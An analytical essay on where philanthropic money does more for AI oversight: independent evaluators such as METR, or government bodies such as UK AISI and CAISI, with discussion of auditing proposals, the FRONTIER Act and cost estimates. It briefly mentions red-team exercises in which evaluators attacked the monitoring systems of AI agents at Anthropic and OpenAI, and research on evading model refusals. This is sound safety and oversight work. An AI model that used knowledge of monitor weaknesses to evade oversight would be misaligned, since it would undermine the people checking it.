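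Giving the money to the agency is also difficult. An agency that accepts private money in effect enlarges the budget Congress set for it, so it needs legal authority to take gifts. The Commerce Department has such authority, under 15 U.S.C. 1522, for gifts that help its work. In principle, a donor could offer equipment or computing power for the testing centre's work, but the department could refuse, and nobody could use the gift as a disguised supplement to an official's pay.

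"Funding civil servants" therefore usually means funding a way for people to enter the civil service. The most direct way is a secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. A university, state government or eligible nonprofit lends an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, which the agency can extend by up to two more. The agency may reimburse all, some or none of the person's pay. A donor can support the home institution, which keeps paying the researcher during the placement. Section 209 does not prevent this, because Congress has specifically authorised it. For-profit companies cannot take part, so Apollo, now a public benefit corporation, could not lend staff this way.

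Fellowships reach people who don't already work for a suitable institution. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with expertise in emerging technology and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Section 209 applies to the executive branch, so fellows in Congress are covered by separate House and Senate ethics rules. Donors typically pay for selection, training and living costs, which critics see as a way to buy influence. If a fellow later takes a permanent government job, the donor's money has led to much more than a year of work, and the public pays the salary from then on.

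Tech Talent Project suggests some less visible ways for donors to help: paying nonprofits to find candidates, prepare technologists who have never worked in government, and help agencies shorten the wait between interview and offer. This could cost very little per hire, but only where the agency has vacancies and money for salaries.

That leaves advocacy for larger budgets. American charities can do some lobbying, within limits, while private foundations generally cannot earmark grants for it. Individual donors have more freedom, particularly if they give to 501(c)(4) organisations. A campaign could secure money for far more staff than the donor could fund directly, but it could also fail and add none.

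Britain has similar routes under different rules. The Civil Service Code forbids officials to accept benefits that might reasonably seem to compromise their judgement, which makes a private salary top-up hard to justify. But the AI Security Institute can take people on secondment or consulting contracts, and DSIT brings in outside specialists through its Expert Exchange Programme. A donor could support the organisation that lends them. The government also accepts some help in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so these credits do not fund oversight of the companies.

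### A grant to defend UK AISI

In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that advises officials on AI and biosecurity. The money went towards opinion polling and a communications team, not civil servants. The team would defend Britain's position on AI safety in the press and coordinate messages with like-minded groups. Founders Pledge believed that political support for UK AISI had weakened, that a government could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build, and that defending the institute would cost far less than rebuilding it.

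At the 2026 exchange rate, $100,000 was about £74,000, or roughly 0.1% of the institute's £66 million annual funding. The campaign would have needed to reduce the chance of the institute losing a year's funding by only slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point to protect, on average, more public money than it cost. But nobody could detect an effect that small, so a donor has to trust Founders Pledge's judgement of the politics.

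By September Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister. In October the Treasury promised UK AISI an extra £120 million, and in November Burnham called it "a global asset". The campaign may have helped, or the institute may never have been in as much danger as Founders Pledge feared. The surge in AI-enabled cyberattacks probably did more for its standing than any news coverage could. A donor considering the same grant now would be defending an institute with a growing budget and the prime minister's support, so the money might achieve more in a country whose government has not yet hired any testers.

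## The case for public authority with outside testing

A government can set safety requirements, decide who is competent to check compliance and penalise companies that fall short, while leaving most of the checking to private bodies. Company accounts already work roughly this way. Private firms audit the books, and public authorities set the rules and punish negligent auditors.

Under such a system, a donor could usefully support either side. A grant to an evaluator would pay for the checks, while funding for officials would help them work out what the checks should cover and whether the evaluator had done them properly.

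### The argument of *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this arrangement. The audits it describes are broader than evaluations. An auditor with access to confidential information would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Those practices include how the company protects model weights from theft, how it uses unreleased models internally, and how its managers make decisions about safety. A finding would lapse once the facts behind it changed, for example after a major update to the model.

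Audits would come in four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk was among the first audits at this level. The leading developers should soon move up a level, where auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

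Brundage and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't do all this themselves because frontier models change quickly, judging them takes deep specialist knowledge, and auditors need continuing access to a company's internal processes and data. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough people who can do this work, and to adapt as fast as the industry does.

That is less true of Britain's government, and Brundage and colleagues themselves credit the British and American institutes with finding problems that developers fixed before release. The argument is more convincing when applied to scale. A government would need many more people to interview staff, inspect security and follow safety decisions at every leading developer year-round than to test new models as they appear. Even a government that can attract good engineers might not want to employ that many.

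Their other objection is that governments already regulate companies and make national security policy, so if they were also the only auditors, one institution would control nearly all oversight of AI. Private auditors have different incentives and would fail in different ways. The worry is more concrete now that the Trump administration has made decisions this year about which companies could use new models. If the government were the only auditor, an administration could go easy on a developer it favoured, and nobody else would have seen enough to object.

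A purely private system would fail for other reasons. Without public rules, nothing guarantees that an auditor is competent or independent, and nobody punishes one whose report is careless or misleading. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. AI auditors would be especially exposed to this because there are so few frontier developers. A firm that audits only those developers might lose a fifth of its market when one client leaves, while an accounting firm can find another client.

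The paper therefore asks several things of governments:

- Set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.
- Protect auditors and safety researchers from legal liability if they act in good faith and follow established practice.
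- Require audits when buying frontier AI, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence.
- Settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and insist that frontier companies selling to government have explicit cover.
- Help pay for the research and trials needed to make the two highest levels of assurance possible.

It also asks philanthropists to fund public assessments of how good the audits and auditors are. These assessments could help officials tell a rigorous auditor from a lenient one, though the grants would pay for neither testing nor civil servants.

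Many of the paper's nearly 50 authors have an interest in its advice. They include staff of METR, Apollo and other organisations that would get more work if governments followed it. On the other hand, the same advice would put those organisations under a supervisor able to shut them out of the market. Dean Ball, who argued for a larger federal testing institute, is an author too, so the paper's preference for private auditors evidently doesn't require hostility to public testing. (Not every author endorses every claim.)

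### Who should develop which test

A mostly private system still leaves some tests to governments. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide which ones. The memo is about developing tests, which means writing the questions or tasks, working out how to get the best performance from a model, and deciding how to score it. A different organisation can run the finished test.

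The paper compares four approaches. A government institute can develop a test alone, which suits work involving secret information and limits AI companies' involvement, but is expensive and does nothing to strengthen outside evaluators. It can hire outside experts to work with its own staff, which brings in specialist knowledge but requires more coordination. A government, foundation or company can fund an outside body to develop the test independently. This allows more experimentation, but officials may know too little about how the test was built to judge its quality. Finally, AI companies can develop tests themselves. They have the expertise and the models, but they also have an interest in favourable results.

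Choosing among these approaches means asking first which organisations can develop the test, and then which of those should. The memo lists eight criteria, though its abstract gives the number as nine. Capability depends on knowledge of the risk, skill with the testing method, clearance to see any classified information, access to the model, and money. The other three criteria help to choose among capable organisations: how urgently anyone needs the test, whether the organisation has good reason to prevent the harm, and how easily others can verify that the test works.

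One of the memo's examples is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for making an advanced biological weapon. Developing this test could require classified information about weapons and extensive access to the model's inner workings. Most outside evaluators lack the necessary clearance, however good their engineers are. Government weapons experts can contribute without anyone sharing secrets outside the state. The developer also has too weak an incentive to look hard for this harm, because it would fall mainly on people other than the developer and its customers. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that public bodies should develop this test in-house.

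They warn against applying the same reasoning to all biological testing. Much of it needs no clearance, because a test can measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory methods and troubleshooting. They want governments to fund several outside bodies to develop tests for whether a model might guide a novice through already public information. Governments might also require AI companies to develop tests, provided outsiders could verify them.

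The memo has no example about general software skill, but its criteria fairly clearly favour outside evaluators. The tasks come from ordinary programming, so nobody needs a clearance, and private organisations employ plenty of people who can write and mark them. The same tasks work on any model, so the people developing them need no special access. METR has already paid for the expensive part, the human attempts, and officials can check the results using its published code and data. Urgency also favours METR, since a ministry starting now would need a long time to catch up.

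A company has an unusual conflict of interest when it tests its own model's coding skill. It normally wants the model to look harmless, but it also wants customers to believe that the model writes excellent code. It might exaggerate the skill in an advertisement and understate it if a high score brought tighter rules. An outside evaluator with no stake in either result is the better choice for this kind of test, and a grant to METR can save a government most of the cost of developing its own test.

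Even so, Thurnherr and colleagues note that interpreting a result accurately can require detailed knowledge of how the test came about. Regulators in other industries describe an "intelligent customer" as one with enough expertise to specify, judge and act on work that others do for it.

The memo also draws on Stein and co-authors (2024), who examined nine auditing regimes in older industries. They found that public bodies, or private auditors appointed by them, tended to do more of the testing and judging where the risk was high and the information sensitive. Too much public involvement could make a regime less efficient. Tests for engineered pathogens or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure involve both high risk and sensitive information, so Stein and co-authors thought a public role in running and interpreting them could be justified.

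This support is modest because the pattern describes how industries divide the work, which may reflect history or lobbying as much as what prevents accidents. Merlin Stein also co-wrote the memo, so the two works are not independent. Still, the study identifies an option that tends to be obscured when the choice is between METR and UK AISI, in which a public body chooses the private experts who do the testing.

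### What Britain and the EU already buy

UK AISI does its own testing and also buys testing from others. In October 2024 it wanted to "massively increase" its collection of evaluations by getting them from outside. According to a contract notice from DSIT (2025), the institute's parent department, the firm Smarter Society won £2.3 million to administer a fund for this purpose until the following March. The institute also wanted research on how often models refuse harmful requests and how people get round those refusals.

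In July 2025, Rethink Priorities UK, part of a nonprofit research group, won a larger contract of £5 million to research and evaluate models' hacking skills and ability to act autonomously, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). The department had first estimated the contract at £2.5 million. It received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, and weighted quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%.

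The 18 bids suggest that a government with money can find outside help, though some of the bidders may not be good evaluators. Because quality counts for 70% of the marks, somebody has to be able to judge it, and a department without technical staff would probably have to rely on price and reputation. UK AISI's engineers therefore make its outside contracts more valuable. The £5 million is equivalent to about 8% of the institute's annual public funding, so Britain is still some way from having outside bodies do most of the work.

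The EU AI Office pays METR for advice rather than testing, under a contract that METR describes as a small part of its income. METR is helping the regulator learn how to judge the risk of losing control of AI. A donor who funds METR may therefore be paying indirectly for better-informed EU officials.

Article 92 of the AI Act also gives the EU a legal way to bring in outside testers. The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has demanded do not show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint experts for this from the Act's scientific panel or elsewhere, but they must be independent of AI developers.

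Under the enforcement powers due in August 2026, the Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. An expert from an outside evaluator could then examine the model against its developer's wishes. But the power is useful only if the AI Office has people who can tell when an evaluation is needed, choose the right experts and understand their report.

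### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the U.S. Congress, H.R. 9925, would create something close to the system that Brundage and colleagues describe. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other members of the House (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

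The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and provides for two kinds of outside check. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own published safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.

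The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period, would also need an "independent verification organization" to assess whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license these verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit their proposed methods for approval.

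The verifier would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. It would send each report to the under secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not withhold bad news. The company would then have two weeks to tell the verifier how it was responding to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether the response was enough. The under secretary could order further assessments at any time, for example after a serious incident.

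If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary could also do nothing, but the warning would come from a body licensed by the government and reach an official with the power to act on it. When METR publishes a report today, it has no assurance that the report will reach such an official.

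The bill's weakest point is its definition of adequate safety, which accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier can measure how often a safeguard fails, but whether faster drug discovery is worth a small chance of mass death is a political judgement. The Commons committee wanted such decisions made by a government answerable to Parliament. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private body would make them first, using methods approved by an official. That approval would add little unless the under secretary had staff who could find flaws in the methods.

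Verifiers would also have unusual legal protection. Nobody could sue them over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This protection may be necessary, since few organisations would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them. The main sanction for poor work would then be losing the licence. The under secretary would have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

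The idea of licensed verifiers comes from Fathom, a group that includes an author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom writer complained that the country relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal about their products. Some companies objected to an earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

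In that draft, the Commerce Department's testing centre, now CAISSI, would have licensed the verifiers. The July bill gives the job to the under secretary, who would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. That is very little time for a new office to recruit people who understand frontier AI. The EU gave a regulator powers before it had the staff to use them fully, and the FRONTIER Act could easily repeat that mistake. If the bill looked likely to pass, finding technologists for the under secretary's office might do more for oversight than funding another team of testers, because the whole system would depend on those first rules.

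### The White House deadline

Six companies are due to hire outside auditors much sooner, without any law. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and a board committee to receive all their reports. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

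Officials met the companies on December 3 to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by that date to review compliance.

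A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before deciding what the auditor should check. Hiring early is fine if the auditor helps make the standards stricter. But Brundage and colleagues stress that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them, and under the accord the companies set their own standards. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had met all of them and reveal very little about whether its models were safe.

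### Who chooses the auditor

The British, European and American arrangements all use outside bodies, but they give governments very different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | Who selects the outside body | Who pays | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI contracts | The institute's parent department | The British government | UK AISI and its parent department |
| EU evaluations under Article 92 | The European Commission | Presumably the Commission; the article names no payer | The Commission |
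| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | The developer | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | Nobody licenses the auditor; officials receive its report |
| FRONTIER Act verification | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Presumably the developer; the bill names no payer | The under secretary, who can revoke the licence |
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | An independent committee of the company's board |

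In both American arrangements, the company picks its own auditor. Banning pay that depends on the audit's result does not fully remove the conflict of interest, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. In an experiment with pollution auditors in India, reports became more accurate when factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. Licensing would at least exclude the least competent candidates. It would also let the government revoke the license of an auditor who was too lenient, while the White House accord gives it nothing comparable to revoke.

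The bill's sponsors seem to have seen the danger. The bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest going further where a risk falls mainly on the public. They propose that a government institute could negotiate access to a model for an evaluator, so that the evaluator did not have to rely on contracts from AI companies. The institute would also learn what those companies had agreed to let evaluators examine.

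METR does not take money from AI companies, so under its present policy it could serve as an auditor in either American arrangement only if someone else paid. If a donor paid, the company would have no fees to withhold, but it could still choose another auditor unless the rules changed.

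## What a donor's dollar buys on each side

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of its US tax filing. CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, gets $10 million a year, which ABC News put at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. A donor's $1 million would equal 12% of METR's 2024 spending, 10% of CAISSI's annual budget and little more than 1% of UK AISI's.

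The three figures cover different kinds of work, and the one for METR is two years old, so they don't show that the money would do ten times as much good at METR as in Britain.

### Spending, pledges and pay

In August 2026, METR announced $71 million in commitments, more than eight times its 2024 spending. Donors may pay this over several years, but even spread over five, it would come to about $14 million a year, more than the US government gives CAISI.

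METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, nearly all of it donations, and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million. A charity may record a pledge for several years as income in the year the donor makes it, so high revenue in one year doesn't show how much the charity can spend every year.

METR received its first large grant through the Audacious Project in October 2024. It supported Canary, a joint project with RAND, an American research institute. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR would develop tests of how well AI systems act autonomously and help companies and governments run them, while RAND would focus on misuse. Some of the grant was therefore meant to help governments, although all of it went to organisations outside government.

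DSIT (2025) allocated UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to maintain its existing operations. At the 2026 exchange rate, £60 million is about $81 million, which matches the ratio that ABC News reported. The £120 million that the Treasury promised in October 2026 would be in addition to this.

Dividing £60 million by the AI Security Institute's 100 or so technical staff gives £600,000 each, but this is a poor guide to what an engineer costs, because the institute also employs non-technical staff, buys computing power and pays contractors. It also lists more than £15 million in research grants among its work, so some of its budget pays for people outside government.

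| Organisation | Annual money | Later promises | Pay of specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $8.2 million spent in 2024 | About $71 million in commitments by August 2026 | Ten of the 11 paid people named in its 2024 filing earned over $215,000 |
| CAISSI | $10 million allocated | | The ordinary federal scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025 |
| UK AISI | £60 million ($81 million) planned for 2026/27 | An extra £120 million ($162 million) | Up to £145,000 ($196,000) below the most senior level |

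The highest earner in METR's filing received about $268,000, including pay from a related organisation. That is a third more than UK AISI's usual maximum, though UK AISI pays its chief research officer more and adds a generous pension. American agencies can also get exceptions to the ordinary pay scale for some specialists. METR had a pay advantage over both governments in 2024, but it was small compared with the packages worth millions that some UK AISI staff turned down from AI companies.

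### A formula for comparing grants

A donor can put the comparison in a simple formula:

V = (W × p × I − A) / C

- V is the value of each dollar.
- W is the amount of work the grant pays for, such as the number of reviews.
- p is the chance that one piece of that work changes a decision by a developer or a government.
- I is the importance of that decision.
- A is the value of what would have happened without the grant.
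- C is the grant's cost.

Nobody can measure p or I precisely, but a donor mostly needs ratios. If METR and CAISI were examining the same model to influence the same release decision, the importance of that decision would cancel out. The donor would then have to judge which does more work per dollar, which is more likely to persuade someone, and which would have done the work without the donation.

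The last term, A, can outweigh the others. If there is a 90% chance that another donor would have paid for exactly the same work, then A is nine-tenths of W × p × I, and the grant is worth a tenth of what it seems. A grant to a less skilled team with no other source of money could easily do more.

The formula also treats every piece of work as equally useful, which is roughly right for a small grant but not for a large one. Officials would probably learn less from a fifth review of the same company in a year than from the first.

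### Illustration: the price of an eleven-week review

METR's recent review of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a convenient example because its staffing is public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks. In staff-years, that is

2.5 × 11 / 52 ≈ 0.53

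ProPublica's summary gives no headcount for METR in 2024, so we estimate the review's cost from METR's pay. METR spent about $4.1 million on salaries that year, half of its total spending, so each dollar of pay came with another dollar of other costs, presumably including payroll taxes, rent and the professionals who attempt its test tasks. The 11 paid people listed in the filing earned about $230,000 each on average, including what the related organisation paid six of them. If all of METR's staff had earned that much, a staff-year would have cost about $465,000 and the review about $246,000.

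This is probably too high for 2024, since tax filings tend to name an organisation's best-paid people. If average pay was $150,000, a staff-year would have cost about $303,000 and the review about $160,000. But pay has probably risen since then, so $160,000 to $250,000 is only a rough estimate for 2026. At that cost, $1 million would buy four to six such reviews.

The developer also contributes to the review. Anthropic paid METR no fee but gave it free tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure how much their models are used. METR also interviewed roughly 15 of the company's employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A donor gets this help for free, but only while the company is willing to give it. If no company agreed to another review, the next $250,000 would have to be spent on something else.

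British officials could do the same work for slightly less. The 0.53 staff-years would cost about $104,000 at UK AISI's usual maximum pay, against $122,000 at the average pay in METR's filing. The $18,000 difference is too small to decide where a donor should give. It would disappear if one team needed an extra two weeks, or if the other had to spend a month negotiating access.

The donor's choice of project matters far more. In early 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents, and METR reports that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities. Estimated by the same method, the exercise cost $17,000 to $27,000. The eleven-week review took about nine times as much staff time, so it would have to do about nine times as much good to be equally worthwhile.

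Lorica connected the review with the unsettled regulatory question of what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. A law that got this right would matter more than a few repairs to one company's software, but the repairs are more likely to happen. METR and Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems, later ran a similar three-week exercise inside OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this.

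The $1 million that pays for two to three staff-years at METR would cover about four years of pay for specialists on secondment to government, at $230,000 a year. The secondments buy more time because the agency supplies the managers, offices and computers. Finding and training candidates would use up some of that advantage, and a newcomer to a ministry may need months to become useful.

Helping an agency recruit could be cheaper still, since taxpayers pay the salary. One extra engineer who stayed for three years would provide about as much staff time as $1 million buys at METR. This holds only if the agency would not have made the hire without the donor's help, and CAISSI cannot hire many people on $10 million a year, however good the candidates.

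### Illustration: a campaign for a larger public budget

Suppose instead that a donor spends $1 million on advocacy to get CAISSI an extra $10 million a year for three years. Success would bring in $30 million. If a dollar at the agency does as much good as a dollar at an evaluator, the campaign matches a $1 million grant to METR when its chance of success is

1 / 30 ≈ 3.3%

If a dollar of agency funding does only half as much good as a dollar at METR, the $30 million is worth $15 million at METR, and the campaign needs a 6.7% chance of success to break even.

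These percentages are how much the campaign must add to the chance that Congress approves the money. If that chance was already 20%, the campaign would have to raise it to 23.3%, or to 26.7% in the less favourable case. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News, and some senators praise its work. Such allies make success more likely, but also make it more likely that the money would have come without the donor.

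Both thresholds are low, and a donor who believed them would nearly always choose advocacy. There are several reasons to set them higher.

Congress decides most agency budgets a year at a time, so the increase may not last. If it had a 70% chance of surviving each renewal, a successful campaign would bring in about $22 million on average, and the chance of success needed to break even would rise from 3.3% to 4.6%.

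The centre might also struggle to use the money. ABC News reports that the centre has lost staff and stopped publishing its research. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April, and the next one left after a few months. It could find it hard to double in size, and hiring in a hurry might lower the quality of its work. But a bigger budget could be what it needs to attract a good director. Valuing an agency dollar at one half seems reasonable to me, but a donor who valued it at a quarter would need a 13.3% chance.

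The calculation also ignores the good the $30 million could have done if Congress had spent it on something else or left it with taxpayers. If a public dollar does half as much good elsewhere as a dollar does at METR, moving it to an equally effective CAISI adds only half as much good as giving METR a dollar, so the threshold is again 6.7%. If CAISI were only half as effective as METR, moving the money would gain nothing, even if the campaign were certain to succeed.

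US law also limits how much charities can lobby. Those that choose to be judged by their lobbying spending may use 20% of their first $500,000 of spending for lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity the size of METR in 2024 could spend about $560,000 on lobbying, so a $1 million campaign would need a larger charity, several charities or more than one year. No more than a quarter of a charity's lobbying allowance may be spent on urging the general public to contact legislators.

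A 501(c)(4) organisation avoids these ceilings, but donors cannot deduct gifts to it from their taxable income, whereas they can deduct gifts to METR. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity, giving $1 million to a 501(c)(4) costs as much as giving $1.54 million to METR. That raises the thresholds from 3.3% to 5.1%, and from 6.7% to 10.3%.

Campaigners can publish research on what CAISSI does, or explain AI testing to journalists, without lobbying in the legal sense, as long as they don't press for a particular vote. Most limits on lobbying don't apply to this work, but it probably has less effect on a single budget line than lobbying would.

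A campaign is also much riskier than a review, since it has only a 5% chance of success. That may not trouble a foundation that makes dozens of such grants, but a person who gives once might reasonably prefer four reviews.

### Whether METR can use another million

METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy staff. At the 2024 cost per head, those 32 people would cost roughly $10 million to $15 million a year. The commitments announced in August could pay for a team of that size for about five to seven years.

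METR presumably plans to grow, since it intends to investigate AI incidents and assess companies' monitoring systems while continuing its earlier work. But unless METR is delaying a particular hire for lack of money, a further $1 million would mostly let it pay its staff for longer. At its present size, the money would cover about one more month, several years from now. By then, the most useful work and the supply of donors may both have changed.

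METR was still asking for donations in December 2026, in *Why donate?*. It refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, so only other people can broaden its donor base. Broadening that base is a better reason to give to METR than any shortage of money for researchers' salaries, but a gift of $50,000 does this almost as well as one of $1 million.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and builds tests for models, received $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26 million from Coefficient in 2026 and less than $700,000 from the only other donor shown for that year. Epoch is not short of money, but a second large donor would make it much less dependent on Coefficient. The same gift would change less at METR, which already has many supporters.

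For a donor who only wants more testing, a smaller project may be the best choice. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI and Apart Research $700,000 for tests that the EU AI Office lacked the capacity to develop. In a case like that, a regulator is waiting for the result, and it is easier to see what wouldn't get done without the grant. Such opportunities are probably rare, and finding them takes time that a donor to METR doesn't have to spend.

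### Whether donations replace public money

A donation adds less than it appears to if a government responds by spending less. UK AISI, for example, is one of METR's funders. If private donors covered all of METR's costs, British officials might decide to stop contributing. METR would then have the same budget as before, and the donations would only have saved the government money.

If a quarter of a grant to METR replaced public money, $1 million would add $750,000 of work, and the rival campaign for CAISSI would break even at 2.5% instead of 3.3%. Donors who support government staff face the same problem. A department that receives four specialists on secondment may put off hiring four of its own, and a legislature may see less need for a testing budget when someone else supplies the computing power.

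METR announced its $71 million in August 2026, and two months later the Treasury promised UK AISI more money, so ministers evidently did not treat METR's private funding as a reason to cut back. But attacks by people using AI were rising sharply that autumn, and the Treasury might have promised even more if METR had raised less. This one case therefore cannot rule out private money displacing some government money.

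Donors and evaluators can reduce the risk by making governments pay for work done specifically for them. Epoch, which has advised both DSIT and the EU AI Office, tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise its clients. Donors' money can then support research that Epoch publishes for everyone. A ministry that pays the full price also has a better idea of what replacing the work would cost, which could help justify hiring its own staff.

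Insisting on payment would be a mistake where the government has no money to pay. An evaluator that refused to help CAISI without a full fee might keep its donors' money from replacing congressional funding, but the test might never happen. The donor has to guess whether the agency can't pay, or could pay but doesn't because evaluators will help without a full fee.

### Competition for the same people

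Extra money buys extra work only if there are people to do it. Beth Barnes named hiring as METR's main constraint, and METR often wants to hire the same people as UK AISI, CAISI and the AI companies. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team that reviewed Anthropic had been discussing a job with the company and turned down its offer.

If a grant lets METR hire someone who would otherwise have joined UK AISI, the donor pays a full salary but adds only the difference between what that person would achieve in the two jobs, which could be negative. The gain is larger if the person would otherwise have gone to a company to make models more capable, or worked in another field. Large grants may also push up salaries across the field, so the same people do the same work for more money.

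The problem affects grants to both sides, so it is a reason to consider funding training more than a reason to prefer either side. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists two training programmes among the grantmaker's successes. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them in the US government. BlueDot Impact has trained more than 4,500 professionals through online courses, including people now at UK AISI and the major AI companies.

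These figures don't show how many would have entered the field anyway, and MATS probably selects people who were already keen. But training at least enlarges the pool that evaluators and governments both recruit from. Training takes time, so a donor worried about models due next year would get more from persuading one experienced engineer to change jobs.

### Coefficient Giving's estimate

Coefficient Giving claims that it can typically point outside donors to grants that are "2-5x as cost-effective" as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. A marginal grant is the last one a funder considers worth making. If that is right, a donor who follows this advice could do as much good with $1 million as Good Ventures would with another $2 million to $5 million.

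The grantmaker gives four reasons. Good Ventures declines some promising opportunities, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy, which leaves them open to other donors. Policy organisations benefit from funders who suit their politics or their country, and many want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. New donors might notice what Coefficient Giving has missed, and it admits it was slow to expand its funding of technical safety research. Finally, it thinks the whole field is underfunded, and estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change.

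The first two reasons are the most convincing. The third is plausible, but it applies only to donors whose judgement is good where Coefficient Giving's is bad. The fourth doesn't support the multiple, because if the whole field is short of money, Good Ventures' last grant is also very valuable, and an outside donor gains no advantage over it.

Coefficient Giving adds that when a grantee wants no more than about half its income to come from Good Ventures, $1 from a new donor can let it accept about $1 more from the foundation. The grantee then receives twice as much, but Good Ventures would probably have spent its dollar on another AI safety grant. The field therefore gains the new donor's dollar, plus any benefit from moving Good Ventures' dollar to this grantee.

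Coefficient Giving also has an interest in the claim, since it was offering advice to people with at least $250,000 a year to give. It published the estimate in October 2025, before METR's large round and Epoch's latest grant. That funding may have used up some of the best opportunities.

The estimate compares an outside donor's options with those of one foundation. Both sets could include evaluators, advocacy and training, so the estimate doesn't compare evaluators with government capacity, which is the main difficulty for a donor choosing between them. METR's accounts and the two public budgets don't directly compare them either, so any ranking of a dollar at METR against a dollar at CAISSI depends on assumptions like those above.

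Coefficient Giving thinks well-chosen grants can be worth two to five times as much as grants at Good Ventures' margin, while the two basic thresholds for the CAISSI campaign differ by a factor of two. If that estimate is even roughly right, finding a neglected project matters at least as much as choosing between evaluators and agencies. For instance, a conservative donor might do more by backing a right-of-centre group that wants Congress to expand CAISSI than by becoming another METR donor, and a European donor might look for a policy group in Brussels that needs to avoid seeming American.

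## Access to models and the right to publish

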